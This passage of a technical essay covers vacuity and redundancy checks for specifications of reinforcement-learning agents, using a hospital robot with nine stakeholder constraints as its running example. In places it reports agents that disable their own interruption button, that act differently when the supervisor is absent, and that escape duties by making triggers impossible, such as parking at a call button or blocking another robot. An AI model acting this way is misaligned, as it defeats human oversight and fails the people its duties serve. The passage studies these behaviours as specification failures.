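Suppose an engineer runs 1,000 episodes. The formula is satisfied in 900 of them, and *reset* matters in 45 of those 900. The score is 1 − 45/900 = 0.95.

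The score ignores the 100 failed episodes, which can hide a serious problem. If the agent stepped on *act* in 60 of them and never reached *reset*, it met its obligation in only 45 of 105 cases, but the score is still 0.95. The engineer should therefore also report how often the response follows the trigger.

A part can also matter without influencing the agent's choices. The clause scores 0 for an agent whose usual route happens to cross *act* and then *reset*, even if the agent would have taken that route without the clause. Other parts score 0 under any policy that ever succeeds. No episode can satisfy F goal after *goal* is replaced with "false", so *goal* matters in every successful episode. Bacchiani flags such parts and uses them only to check that the audit is working.

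### Comparing the score with what was possible

A high score may come from the environment rather than the policy. The *environmental floor* is the lowest score that any policy can reach while satisfying the formula with at least a chosen probability η. If the floor in the example is 0.20, the policy accounts for the remaining 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. If the floor is 0.95, no policy that satisfies the formula with probability at least η could have made the clause matter more often.

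In a small world model, the checker can compute the floor with the kind of linear program that tests limits on expected cost. Let S be the probability that an episode satisfies the formula, and R the probability that it does so and the part matters. The score is 1 − R/S, so it is at most v exactly when

R ≥ (1 − v) · S

For a fixed v, this inequality and the requirement S ≥ η are both linear in the expected numbers of visits. The checker tests v = 0.5, discards the half of the range that cannot contain the floor, and repeats. Ten tests locate the floor to within 0.001.

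The floor doesn't account for how well a policy performs its task. A policy might reach 0.20 only by making long detours through *act*. Bacchiani therefore also compares each trained policy with policies whose probability of satisfying the formula is within 0.02 of its own and whose task reward differs from its own by at most 5% of the reward range. The policy's *excess* is its score minus the average score of these matched policies. A positive excess means the clause matters less often under the trained policy than under the matched ones.

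### Six explanations for the same pass

Bacchiani trained policies with three kinds of reward. The *task-only* reward is given for doing the job, regardless of the formula. The *sparse* reward is given once, at the end of an episode that satisfied the formula. The *shaped* reward adds intermediate rewards as the episode gets closer to satisfying the formula. Most experiments used 50 training runs per reward, differing only in their random numbers.

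The results fall into six groups, which Bacchiani calls regimes.

| Regime | Finding |
|---|---|
| Matched excess | Equally successful policies use the clause differently, and the training reward predicts the difference |
| Invariance | The clause has the same role under every training reward |
| Attenuation | Policies use the clause differently, but the training reward does not predict how |
| Reward/satisfaction trade-off | The policy with the highest task reward is not the one that best satisfies the formula |
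| Learnability or stability split | Some rewards fail to produce a satisfying policy, or do so unreliably |
| Ablation hazard | Weakening the clause and retraining would not be a valid test of its influence |

The environments include three standard benchmarks, three tasks from safe reinforcement learning research, and three from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small environments that expose specification failures.

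| Environment | Clause | Regime | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | After *act*, visit *reset* | Matched excess | Sparse reward makes avoiding *act* more common |
| Taxi | After a maintenance warning, return to the maintenance point | Invariance | Every policy avoids the warning |
| OfficeWorld, hazard | Never touch the decorations | Invariance | Every policy takes a free route around them |
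| OfficeWorld, order | Fetch coffee then mail, or mail then coffee | Attenuation | Each order is idle in about half the cases, whatever the reward |
| Water tank | After switching the valve, keep it there for a while | Invariance and trade-off | With sparse or shaped reward, the clause matters in every successful episode; the best task-only policy satisfies the formula less often |
| 9×9 grid | After repeated contact with bombs, avoid the next | Learnability split | Shaped reward succeeds in 28 of 28 runs, the others in none |
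| 15×9 grid | After coming near an enemy, get away from it | Learnability split | Shaped reward succeeds in 11 of 11 runs, the others in none |
| Absent Supervisor | Avoid punishable acts even when the supervisor is away | Learnability split | Shaped reward reaches probability 1 in all 50 runs, while the others stay at 0.5 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Never press the button that disables interruption | Trade-off | Task-only policies press it in 47 of 50 runs, the others never |
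| Whisky and Gold | Never take the whisky, which makes later moves unreliable | Stability split | Task-only reward succeeds in 27 of 50 runs, the others in all 50 |

Only FrozenLake has a matched excess. Its floor is 0, so nothing on the map forces a policy to avoid *act*. The average excess was +0.237 with sparse reward, −0.073 with task-only reward and −0.165 with shaped reward. These averages compare each policy with the others, so they must roughly cancel out. A negative average therefore doesn't show that a reward encourages the agent to use the clause.

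If each trained policy follows one fixed path, its score is either 0 or 1, and the published averages match 44 of 50 policies avoiding *act* with sparse reward, 28 of 49 with task-only reward and 24 of 50 with shaped reward. The task-only total is 49 because one policy never satisfied the formula. Sparse reward clearly makes avoidance more common, but the difference between the other two could be chance. Sparse reward probably has this effect because an agent exploring at random gets no reward if it steps on *act* and misses *reset*, so its early rewards come more often from paths that avoid both.

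The evidence for the invariance verdicts varies in strength. For Taxi, the evidence is that all 15 trained policies avoided the warning. The three rewards could all lead to this behavior without the environment forcing it, and only a floor of 1 would rule that out.

The main limit of this evidence is that all the environments are small enough for a computer to find the best policy exactly. The learner was also a table of values rather than a neural network. The FrozenLake result held when Bacchiani changed the size of the reward, the learning settings and the learning algorithm, but it concerns one clause on one small map. In a larger environment, an engineer could still estimate the score from sampled episodes. The floor would be harder to obtain because it depends on every possible policy, so the engineer would have to approximate it.

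### Why retraining without a clause can mislead

A developer might test whether a clause influenced training by weakening it, retraining the policy and comparing the results. Bacchiani proves that this test can be uninformative. Suppose every episode that satisfies a strong formula also satisfies a weak one. A policy that satisfies the strong formula with probability 1 then satisfies the weak one with probability 1 too. The sparse reward is highest when the probability of satisfaction is highest, so this policy is optimal for both formulas.

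The hospital would have this problem with C8. A policy that always avoids the blocked corridor can be optimal whether or not the reward includes C8, so both training runs could produce it. If they produce different policies, the two may simply be equally good.

The theorem also covers the shaped reward. Each payment along the way is the change in a quantity Φ, which measures how close the episode is to satisfying the formula. Over an episode of H steps, the intermediate values cancel:

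[Φ(1) − Φ(0)] + [Φ(2) − Φ(1)] + … + [Φ(H) − Φ(H−1)] = Φ(H) − Φ(0)

The policy cannot affect Φ(0), and Φ(H) takes one value for every episode that satisfies the formula and a single lower value for every episode that does not. The expected total is therefore c + k · P(satisfied), with k > 0, so the same policies are optimal as under the sparse reward. Other kinds of shaping may change which policies are optimal.

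Many clauses fail simpler checks before the theorem becomes relevant. Bacchiani examined 173 published formulas from two reinforcement learning projects, containing 4,526 parts. For 3,482 of these parts, weakening the part gave the same formula as weakening another part, so an experiment could not tell the two apart. Another check flagged 1,297 parts as necessary for the whole formula, some of which had also failed the first check. 631 parts (14%) passed these checks.

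A valid experiment needs two objectives, neither of which entails the other. Bacchiani ran one on FrozenLake, with one objective requiring a visit to *act* and the other forbidding it. A policy can fully satisfy either objective and earn the same task reward. All 50 runs for each objective learned what it required, and the two groups visited clearly different squares. A statistical measure of the distance between the groups was 0.618, while chance differences between runs would rarely exceed 0.026. This confirms that the method can detect an influence on training. But agents trained to do opposite things should behave differently, so the result gives little idea of how much an ordinary safety clause influences a policy.

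The theorem also does not rule out the simpler test, because it covers which policies are optimal, not which of them training finds. The sparse and shaped rewards have the same optimal policies on FrozenLake but led to different rates of avoidance. If 50 runs with a clause and 50 without it differed that consistently, the clause would have affected training, even if every resulting policy were optimal. A difference between just two runs would be much weaker evidence.

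### What sampling can show

When a world model is too large for exact calculation, the engineer has to estimate these quantities from sampled episodes. Suppose the trigger never occurs in n independent episodes. If its true probability per episode is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper 95% confidence limit on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 episodes, the limit is about 0.3%. Medical researchers call this calculation the *rule of three* and use it for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and warns that seeing no events does not prove that a treatment lacks the suspected effect. For 99% confidence, replacing the 3 with about 4.6 raises the limit to 0.46%.

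With a limit of 0.3%, a robot that makes 50 trips a day, each counted as one episode, could still find its corridor blocked about once a week. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the engineer would need about three million episodes without a blockage. The episodes must also be independent and resemble those in the real hospital. If the simulator never blocks the corridor, running more episodes will keep lowering the limit, but the result will apply only to the simulator.

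The number of episodes also overstates how thoroughly a test has covered the response. In the earlier example, *reset* mattered in 45 of 900 successful episodes, which puts the score between about 0.93 and 0.96 with 95% confidence. That is a fairly precise estimate of how often the clause matters, but even if the agent always reached *reset* after stepping on *act*, the engineer would have seen only 45 correct responses. The upper limit on its failure rate after the trigger would be about 6.4%, compared with 0.3% if all 900 episodes had tested the response.

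### Tests that never reach the trigger

Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing* defines *strong vacuity* as a part of the specification having no effect for any input, which is the fault a model checker looks for. *Weak vacuity* means that the part had no effect in the tests that were run, which can result from strong vacuity in the system or from a lack of suitable tests.

Looking for weak vacuity can expose bugs that ordinary coverage measures miss. In one example, a circuit must acknowledge every request within two steps. Three tests pass, and together they use every transition in the circuit, but not every transition in the monitor, the small automaton that checks the requirement. One unused monitor transition is for an acknowledgement that arrives when there is no new request. The circuit sends acknowledgements only at steps with a request, so a request with no others after it can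 wait forever. A tester who tries to cover the unused transition will probably try a single request and find the bug.

These checks add little work. If the monitor is deterministic, the tester can mark each transition the tests use, then look for unmarked ones. For an LTL formula, replacing one occurrence of a subformula at a time and checking the recorded runs takes polynomial time.

Random tests can miss a trigger almost entirely. Dokhanchi and colleagues tested a simulated automatic transmission against a requirement that it never shift from second gear to first and back to second within 2.5 seconds. The transmission shifted from second to first in only 11 of 2,000 runs, so the rest did not test the requirement. Only six of 2,000 runs tested another requirement, that the car stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. A third requirement, about engine speed and acceleration,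 was not triggered in 97 of 307 runs.

A test generator can do better by searching for inputs that satisfy the trigger. In later work, Dokhanchi and colleagues first searched for the beginning of an input that makes the trigger occur, then for a continuation that violates the response. *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) uses a statistical model to predict which inputs will satisfy the trigger and concentrates the search on them.

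Both methods need a measure of how close a test came to the trigger. *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic* (Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues, 2019) shows that the usual measure can mix up the trigger and the response. In the paper's example, a request counts when its signal reaches 4, and the system must then raise a grant signal to 4 within two time units. In one test, the requests peak at 5 and the grant only at 1. The usual measure puts the violation at 1 unit, because lowering the requests by that much would remove them, but the system's response is 3 units short. The paper therefore measures inputs and outputs separately. In another test, where no request reaches 4, the *input vacuity* is 2, so the generator has to raise the request signal by at least 2 units before the requirement applies.

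Steered tests show how a policy responds to a trigger, but not how often the trigger occurs, because the generator is set up to produce it. The engineer therefore needs random episodes to compute the vacuity score and steered episodes to test the response. For C8, the engineer may also have to start an episode with the robot already at the obstruction, since no ordinary input will bring this policy there.

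Tests for AI agents built on language models often lack a check for vacuity. Developers usually write the pass-or-fail gates by hand, for example as a command or a set of tests that must succeed before the agent's work counts as finished. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that these gates can also pass vacuously and that no automatic way to detect this exists. A simple start would be to mark which branches of a gate the tests have used, as Ball and Kupferman do for specifications written as programs.

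### Avoiding a hazard and escaping a duty

A score of 1 can result from good or bad behaviour. The OfficeWorld agent that walks around the decorations and a hospital robot that stays out of an often-blocked corridor both avoid hazards, and nobody wants those triggers to occur. But suppose the robot learns to park in front of the nurses' call button. It then satisfies C1, the nurses' constraint, by preventing calls rather than answering them. Both *arrive* in C1 and *retreat* in C8 score 1.

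Automatic tools do produce such strategies. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes two robots in a maze of six cells. A synthesis tool has to find a strategy that makes one robot keep visiting two corners, assuming that the other robot keeps visiting the remaining two. Both robots have to pass through the same middle cells, and the first could wait its turn. Instead, the tool produced a strategy in which the first robot waits for the other to move up, enters one of the corners the other needs, and stays there forever. The other robot can no longer visit both of its corners, so the assumption is false and the first robot no longer has to keep visiting its own.

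Majumdar and colleagues prevent this by requiring that, at every point, the other robot still has some way to meet its assumption. Their algorithm finds the strategy in which the robots take turns, and its worst-case running time grows at the same rate as the standard method's. No LTL formula can express this requirement, because an LTL formula describes one behaviour at a time and the requirement concerns which futures remain possible.

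The hospital can apply a similar test to C1 by checking that a call is still possible from every state the policy can reach. The robot parked in front of the call button fails this test. C8 should not have to pass it, because it is acceptable for a policy to make obstructions impossible. Someone therefore has to decide whether each constraint's trigger is an event to prevent or a need to serve. When two policies are otherwise equal, Bacchiani advises preferring the one that exercises a clause more often. This makes sense for a duty like C1, but for a hazard it could favour the robot that drives into blocked corridors.

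The wording of a constraint can determine whether an escape counts as a violation. In Safe Interruptibility, the formula forbids pressing the button that disables interruption, so the 47 task-only policies that pressed it failed. If the formula had required only that the agent stop when interrupted, all 47 would have satisfied it vacuously, because pressing the button prevents every interruption.

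## Deciding whether to drop, keep or rewrite a flagged constraint

After the four stages, the hospital has findings on C2, C5, C6, C7, C8 and the pair C3 and C9, and has to decide what to do about each. The rule writers who worked with Feng and colleagues also had problems to resolve. They found the tool's explanations clear but asked for a method to resolve the problems.

Skipping a redundant constraint is a better default than deleting it, because it saves just as much verification time and keeps the constraint on the list. The hospital's verifier can skip C5, the visitors' constraint, because C3 and C4 already guarantee it. If the hospital deleted C5, nobody would check it again when C3 or C4 changed. To skip constraints, the hospital can run the deletion procedure for redundant constraints on a working copy of the list, send that copy to the verifier, and keep the full list intact.

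### An action for each cause

| Cause | Example | Run the verifier? | What to repair | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | C3 and C9 | On one of the two | Nothing, unless one is a copying mistake | Did both groups mean the same thing? |
| Subsumed by one constraint | C2 | Not while C1 stands | Nothing | Does management need its limit met more reliably than the nurses need theirs? |
| Implied by several together | C5 | Not while C3 and C4 stand | Nothing | Was the overlap intended? |
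| Trigger impossible by definition | C7 | Not until rewritten | The constraint | What did the insurer mean? |
| Trigger missing from the world model | C6 | After the repair | The model, if the event can happen | Can the event happen in this building? |
| Trigger avoided by the policy | C8 | Yes, for every policy | Usually nothing | Is the trigger a hazard to avoid or a need to serve? |

An impossible trigger often results from a mistake in a comparison. *Hanfor* (Hauff, Henkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a requirement that would have set a vehicle's speed above 100, although its permitted range was 0 to 100. The person formalising it had chosen the wrong comparison sign. C7 could contain the same kind of mistake. If the insurer meant "below 10", deleting C7 would remove a useful constraint that needed only a small correction.

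A duplicate can also be a sign of a mistake. Henkel and colleagues warn that copying a line and confusing its variables can make a specification both redundant and incomplete. Suppose the union copied the safety officer's rule, intending to change "person" to "bed" but forgetting to. The hospital would then have two rules about people and none about beds, and merging the duplicates would remove the only sign that a rule is missing.

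In a seventh case, one constraint forbids another's trigger. Henkel and colleagues consider this almost always a defect, since the second constraint has no function. The dialysis machine's redundant requirement is a counterexample, because it specifies what to do if the pressure falls despite the rule against it. Developers should keep such a constraint and test it in a model where the first rule can fail.

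### Deliberate repetition

Henkel and colleagues give several reasons why a specification might repeat itself on purpose. A regulation may require a particular statement, repetition can make a document easier to read, and stakeholders may want to know that their own demand is covered. Visitors looking for a rule about noise near people will find C5 immediately, but without C5 they would have to work it out from C3 and C4. According to Henkel and colleagues, the requirements standard IEEE 830 warns that redundancy can make a document harder to modify, but deliberately does not call it a defect.

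Some specification languages let writers mark such statements as redundant. In JML, a language for specifying Java programs, a writer does this by adding "redundantly" to a clause's keyword. JML's *Redundancy* explains that the marked clause places no new demand on the program. It should follow from the other clauses, which a theorem prover can check, and it shows readers a consequence they might miss. Larch/C++'s *Redundancy in Function Specifications*, from the manual of a similar language for C++, adds that putting the same statements in the main specification could make extra work for programmers. The hospital could mark C2, C5 and C9 as redundant in this way.

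Repetition helps only when the terms are consistent. *Redundancy and Repetition*, part of a critique of an electronic voting standard, accepts that some redundancy can strengthen a document by letting readers check one passage against another. In that standard, however, the redundancy increased the risk that readers would misunderstand the requirements.

### What happens when somebody edits one copy

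Suppose the safety officer adds an exception to C3 so that the robot can hurry away from the exit during a fire alarm. The union's version, C9, has no exception, so the robot still has to move slowly near people. If the robot cannot clear the exit in a minute at that speed, no policy can satisfy both C6 and C9, although the safety officer believes the exception solved the problem.

The best data on what such defects cost come from *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime* (Langenfeld, Post and Podelski, 2016). The paper classifies 588 defects that Bosch engineers reported over four and a half years while developing a voltage converter for hybrid cars. The project ended with about 2,000 system requirements. Requirements reviewers found 509 of the defects, and the other 79 were found later.

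| Defect | Found in review | Found later | Average hours to fix, if found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 175 | 30 | 12 |
| Incomplete | 135 | 19 | 17 |
| Not modifiable | 72 | 3 | 6 |
| Ambiguous | 41 | 7 | 11 |
| Not traceable | 35 | 10 | 4 |
| Not verifiable | 29 | 0 | – |
| Inconsistent | 22 | 9 | 29 |
| Not ranked | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Inconsistencies were rare but took the longest to fix. The worst took 86 hours and involved 16 requirements, spread across different documents, that set interacting conditions on error signals. Langenfeld, Post and Podelski attribute the low number of inconsistencies partly to having the same requirements engineers for the whole project, but nine hospital groups that write separately don't have that continuity.

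These figures do not show how many defects redundancy caused, because the closest category, poor organisation of the document, combines duplicated requirements with misplaced ones and broken links. It accounts for 35 of the defects found in review. The evidence about copying is better. Most of the 85 defects in wording came from copying requirements that already had the fault, though reviewers caught all of them and most were cosmetic. Juergens and colleagues found copies that no longer matched, and strongly suspect that such differences cause errors in finished systems. However, they did not confirm that any of the differences was an error, and they call their results inconclusive.

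Juergens and colleagues also traced 20 groups of repeated passages into the programs built from them. Sometimes the programmers had written one shared piece of code, and sometimes they had copied the code. In other cases they had written the same function more than once, which is harder to detect because the versions look different.

The Bosch engineers limited one kind of mismatch by naming each number and storing its value in a single database. The hospital could do the same with the speed that counts as *slow*, so that C3 and C9 always change together. Named values have their own risks, since 86 of the Bosch defects concerned them, including 18 where nobody had filled in the value. Software can find many such mistakes automatically.

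### A record for each skipped constraint

To skip a constraint safely, the hospital has to know why it was safe and when it stops being safe. This is a possible record for C5:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Constraint | G(person → quiet), with the visitors' original sentence |
| Finding | Implied by C3 and C4 |
| Rests on | Version 1 of C3 and version 1 of C4 |
| Proof | The unsatisfiable core C3, C4 and ¬C5, with the solver's name and version |
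| World model | None, because the entailment holds in every model |
| Shared terms | All three constraints use the same definitions of *person*, *slow* and *quiet* |
| Check again if | Somebody withdraws or edits C3, C4 or C5, changes a required probability, or gives one constraint its own definition of a term |

The record for C6 would include the version of the world model and the fact that no state has the label *alarm*. Any new version of the model would require a new check. The record for C7 would include the gauge's range and a requirement to check again if the hospital replaces the battery system.

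A skipped constraint counts as proved for a policy only if the verifier has proved, for that policy, the constraints it depends on. If the verifier runs out of time on C4, the status of C5 is unknown too. If C4 fails, the verifier has to check C5 separately, because C5 still holds if the robot is noisy only when nobody is near. The recorded dependencies also must not be circular. If C9 depends on C3, the verifier has to check C3 directly.

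Users of Hanfor, a tool that Hauff and colleagues describe, have formalised more than 10,000 requirements with it. After an analysis, a person decides whether a finding calls for a corrected formula, is a side effect of the formalisation that can be ignored, or is a real defect. Hanfor attaches each finding to the requirement as a tag and saves a snapshot of the project whenever the customer updates the requirements document. Hauff and colleagues found that tags often didn't convey enough of the reasoning, so they added a comment field to each tag.

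### When the patients withdraw C4

Suppose the patients no longer mind the robot's noise and withdraw C4. The engineer searches the records for C4 and finds that C5 is the only constraint whose redundancy depended on it. She repeats the entailment test without C4, and the solver finds a behaviour that violates only C5, in which the robot passes somebody slowly and noisily. C5 is no longer redundant, so the engineer puts it back on the verifier's list.

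The policy already in use does not need a new proof. The verifier proved that it satisfies C3 and C4, and withdrawing C4 does not change how the robot behaves, so the robot is still quiet near people. Under the next policy it may not be, because developers no longer have to make the robot quiet when it is slow, so the verifier has to check C5 for every later policy. If the hospital had deleted C5 earlier, a noisy policy could pass every remaining constraint, and visitors would lose their protection because of the patients' decision.

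Adding a constraint or making C4 stricter requires less rechecking. C5 stays redundant because these edits can only rule out more behaviours, but the engineer still has to check whether they create a contradiction or make other constraints redundant. If the nurses relax their limit from 5 minutes to 15, C2 implies C1 instead of the other way round.

### Verifying a redundant constraint anyway

Some engineers would verify C5 even though C3 and C4 imply it. Van den Brand and Groote argue for this kind of duplication in general. They estimate that people make mistakes in at least one in a thousand simple tasks, and in one in a hundred or one in ten harder ones, while critical systems should fail only about once in 10¹⁰ times. Better training and programming languages cannot close that gap. An engineer who needs a more reliable bridge can use two columns where one would be enough. If each fails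 with probability 10⁻⁵, and the failures are independent, both fail with probability 10⁻¹⁰. For software, Van den Brand and Groote recommend describing the same system in several ways and comparing the descriptions.

The redundancy check already makes part of this comparison. Two people formalised C3 and C9 separately, and the check showed that their formulas agree. If one had made a mistake that the other did not, the formulas would probably have differed. An overlap that stakeholders expected but the checker did not find is therefore worth investigating.

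Verifying C5 as well can catch errors that occur after this comparison, such as a mistake in converting a formula into the verifier's input format, or a bug in the verifier. Such bugs are a practical concern for learned policies. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests neural network verifiers on networks trained to give wrong answers at 206 chosen inputs but behave correctly on most others, so that a quick search would not find the errors. Any tool that reports such a network as verified is wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT later took the top two places in the 2025 verification contest, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026)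 includes results for a version of the benchmark.

If the verifier reports that C3 and C4 hold but C5 fails, there is an error, because that combination is impossible. Kaulen and colleagues describe a rule for settling disagreements between tools, under which a tool that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. The rule would help here because the engineer can replay the counterexample to C5 in the world model. If the robot does pass somebody noisily in the replay, it also violates C3 or C4, so the verifier was wrong to report that both hold. If the replay shows no violation, the error is in the check of C5.

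If all three constraints pass, the result is only weak support. A verifier that passes everything would also pass C5, and a wrong world model would affect all three proofs, so the failures are not independent, unlike those of the two columns in the example. Running a second verifier on C3 and C4 would probably catch more errors than running the first one on C5.

The usual objection to keeping redundant constraints is the extra computation, which is small if they are rare. They made up only 1.4% of the public automotive sets, but verifying them for every version of a policy would still add up. A reasonable compromise is to skip redundant constraints during development and verify the full list once for the policy that the hospital will use. The developers can also monitor the skipped constraints in simulated episodes, which takes much less computation than proving them. JML allows similar checks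 while a program runs, and a violation means either that the supposed implication is false or that the program or its caller has broken the specification.

### Counting satisfied stakeholders

If the hospital counts satisfied constraints, the candidate policy scores nine out of nine. The fire service counts as fully satisfied, although C6 protects nobody because the model has no alarms. The insurer and the porters also count as satisfied, although the triggers of C7 and C8 never occur.

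Constraints that cannot fail raise every policy's score. With C6 and C7 on the list, a policy that violated everything else would still score two out of nine, or 22%. Duplicates, by contrast, can change how policies compare. Suppose policy A drives fast but quietly past people, violating C3 and C9. Policy B takes eight minutes to answer some calls and is noisy when it moves slowly through empty corridors, violating C1 and C4. Both score seven out of nine, although A fails to meet one demand and B fails to meet two. A group could exploit this by submitting the same demand several times in different words.

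Giving each group equal weight would prevent that. The neural network competition does something similar by scaling each benchmark to the same maximum score, however many problems it contains. Equal weighting would not help with C3 and C9, because they come from different groups. The policy met both, but they amount to one demand, so whether to count them once or twice depends on whether the score measures separate demands met or groups satisfied.

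One proposal is to replace the single count with three labels for constraints that hold: "satisfied and exercised", "satisfied but never triggered" and "implied by" followed by the names of the other constraints. For the candidate policy, the report would look like this:

| Constraint | Contributed by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Nurses | Satisfied and exercised |
| C2 | Management | Implied by C1 |
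| C3 | Safety officer | Satisfied and exercised |
| C4 | Patients | Satisfied and exercised |
| C5 | Visitors | Implied by C3 and C4 |
| C6 | Fire service | Satisfied but never triggered: the model has no alarms |
| C7 | Insurer | Satisfied but never triggered: the gauge stops at 100 |
| C8 | Porters | Satisfied but never triggered: the policy avoids the corridor |
| C9 | Union | Implied by C3 |

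Of the nine satisfied constraints, three were exercised, three were implied by others and three were never triggered. The right response to each untriggered constraint depends on why it was never triggered. The fire service should ask for a better model and the insurer should correct its formula, but the porters may be content with a robot that stays out of their corridor.

A constraint labelled "implied" could also have a trigger that never occurs. If the visitors had asked for quiet near people on the roof terrace, C3 and C4 would imply their constraint even if the robot never went there. The hospital should therefore check whether each implied constraint's trigger occurs in any state the policy can reach, and report the result alongside the "implied" label.
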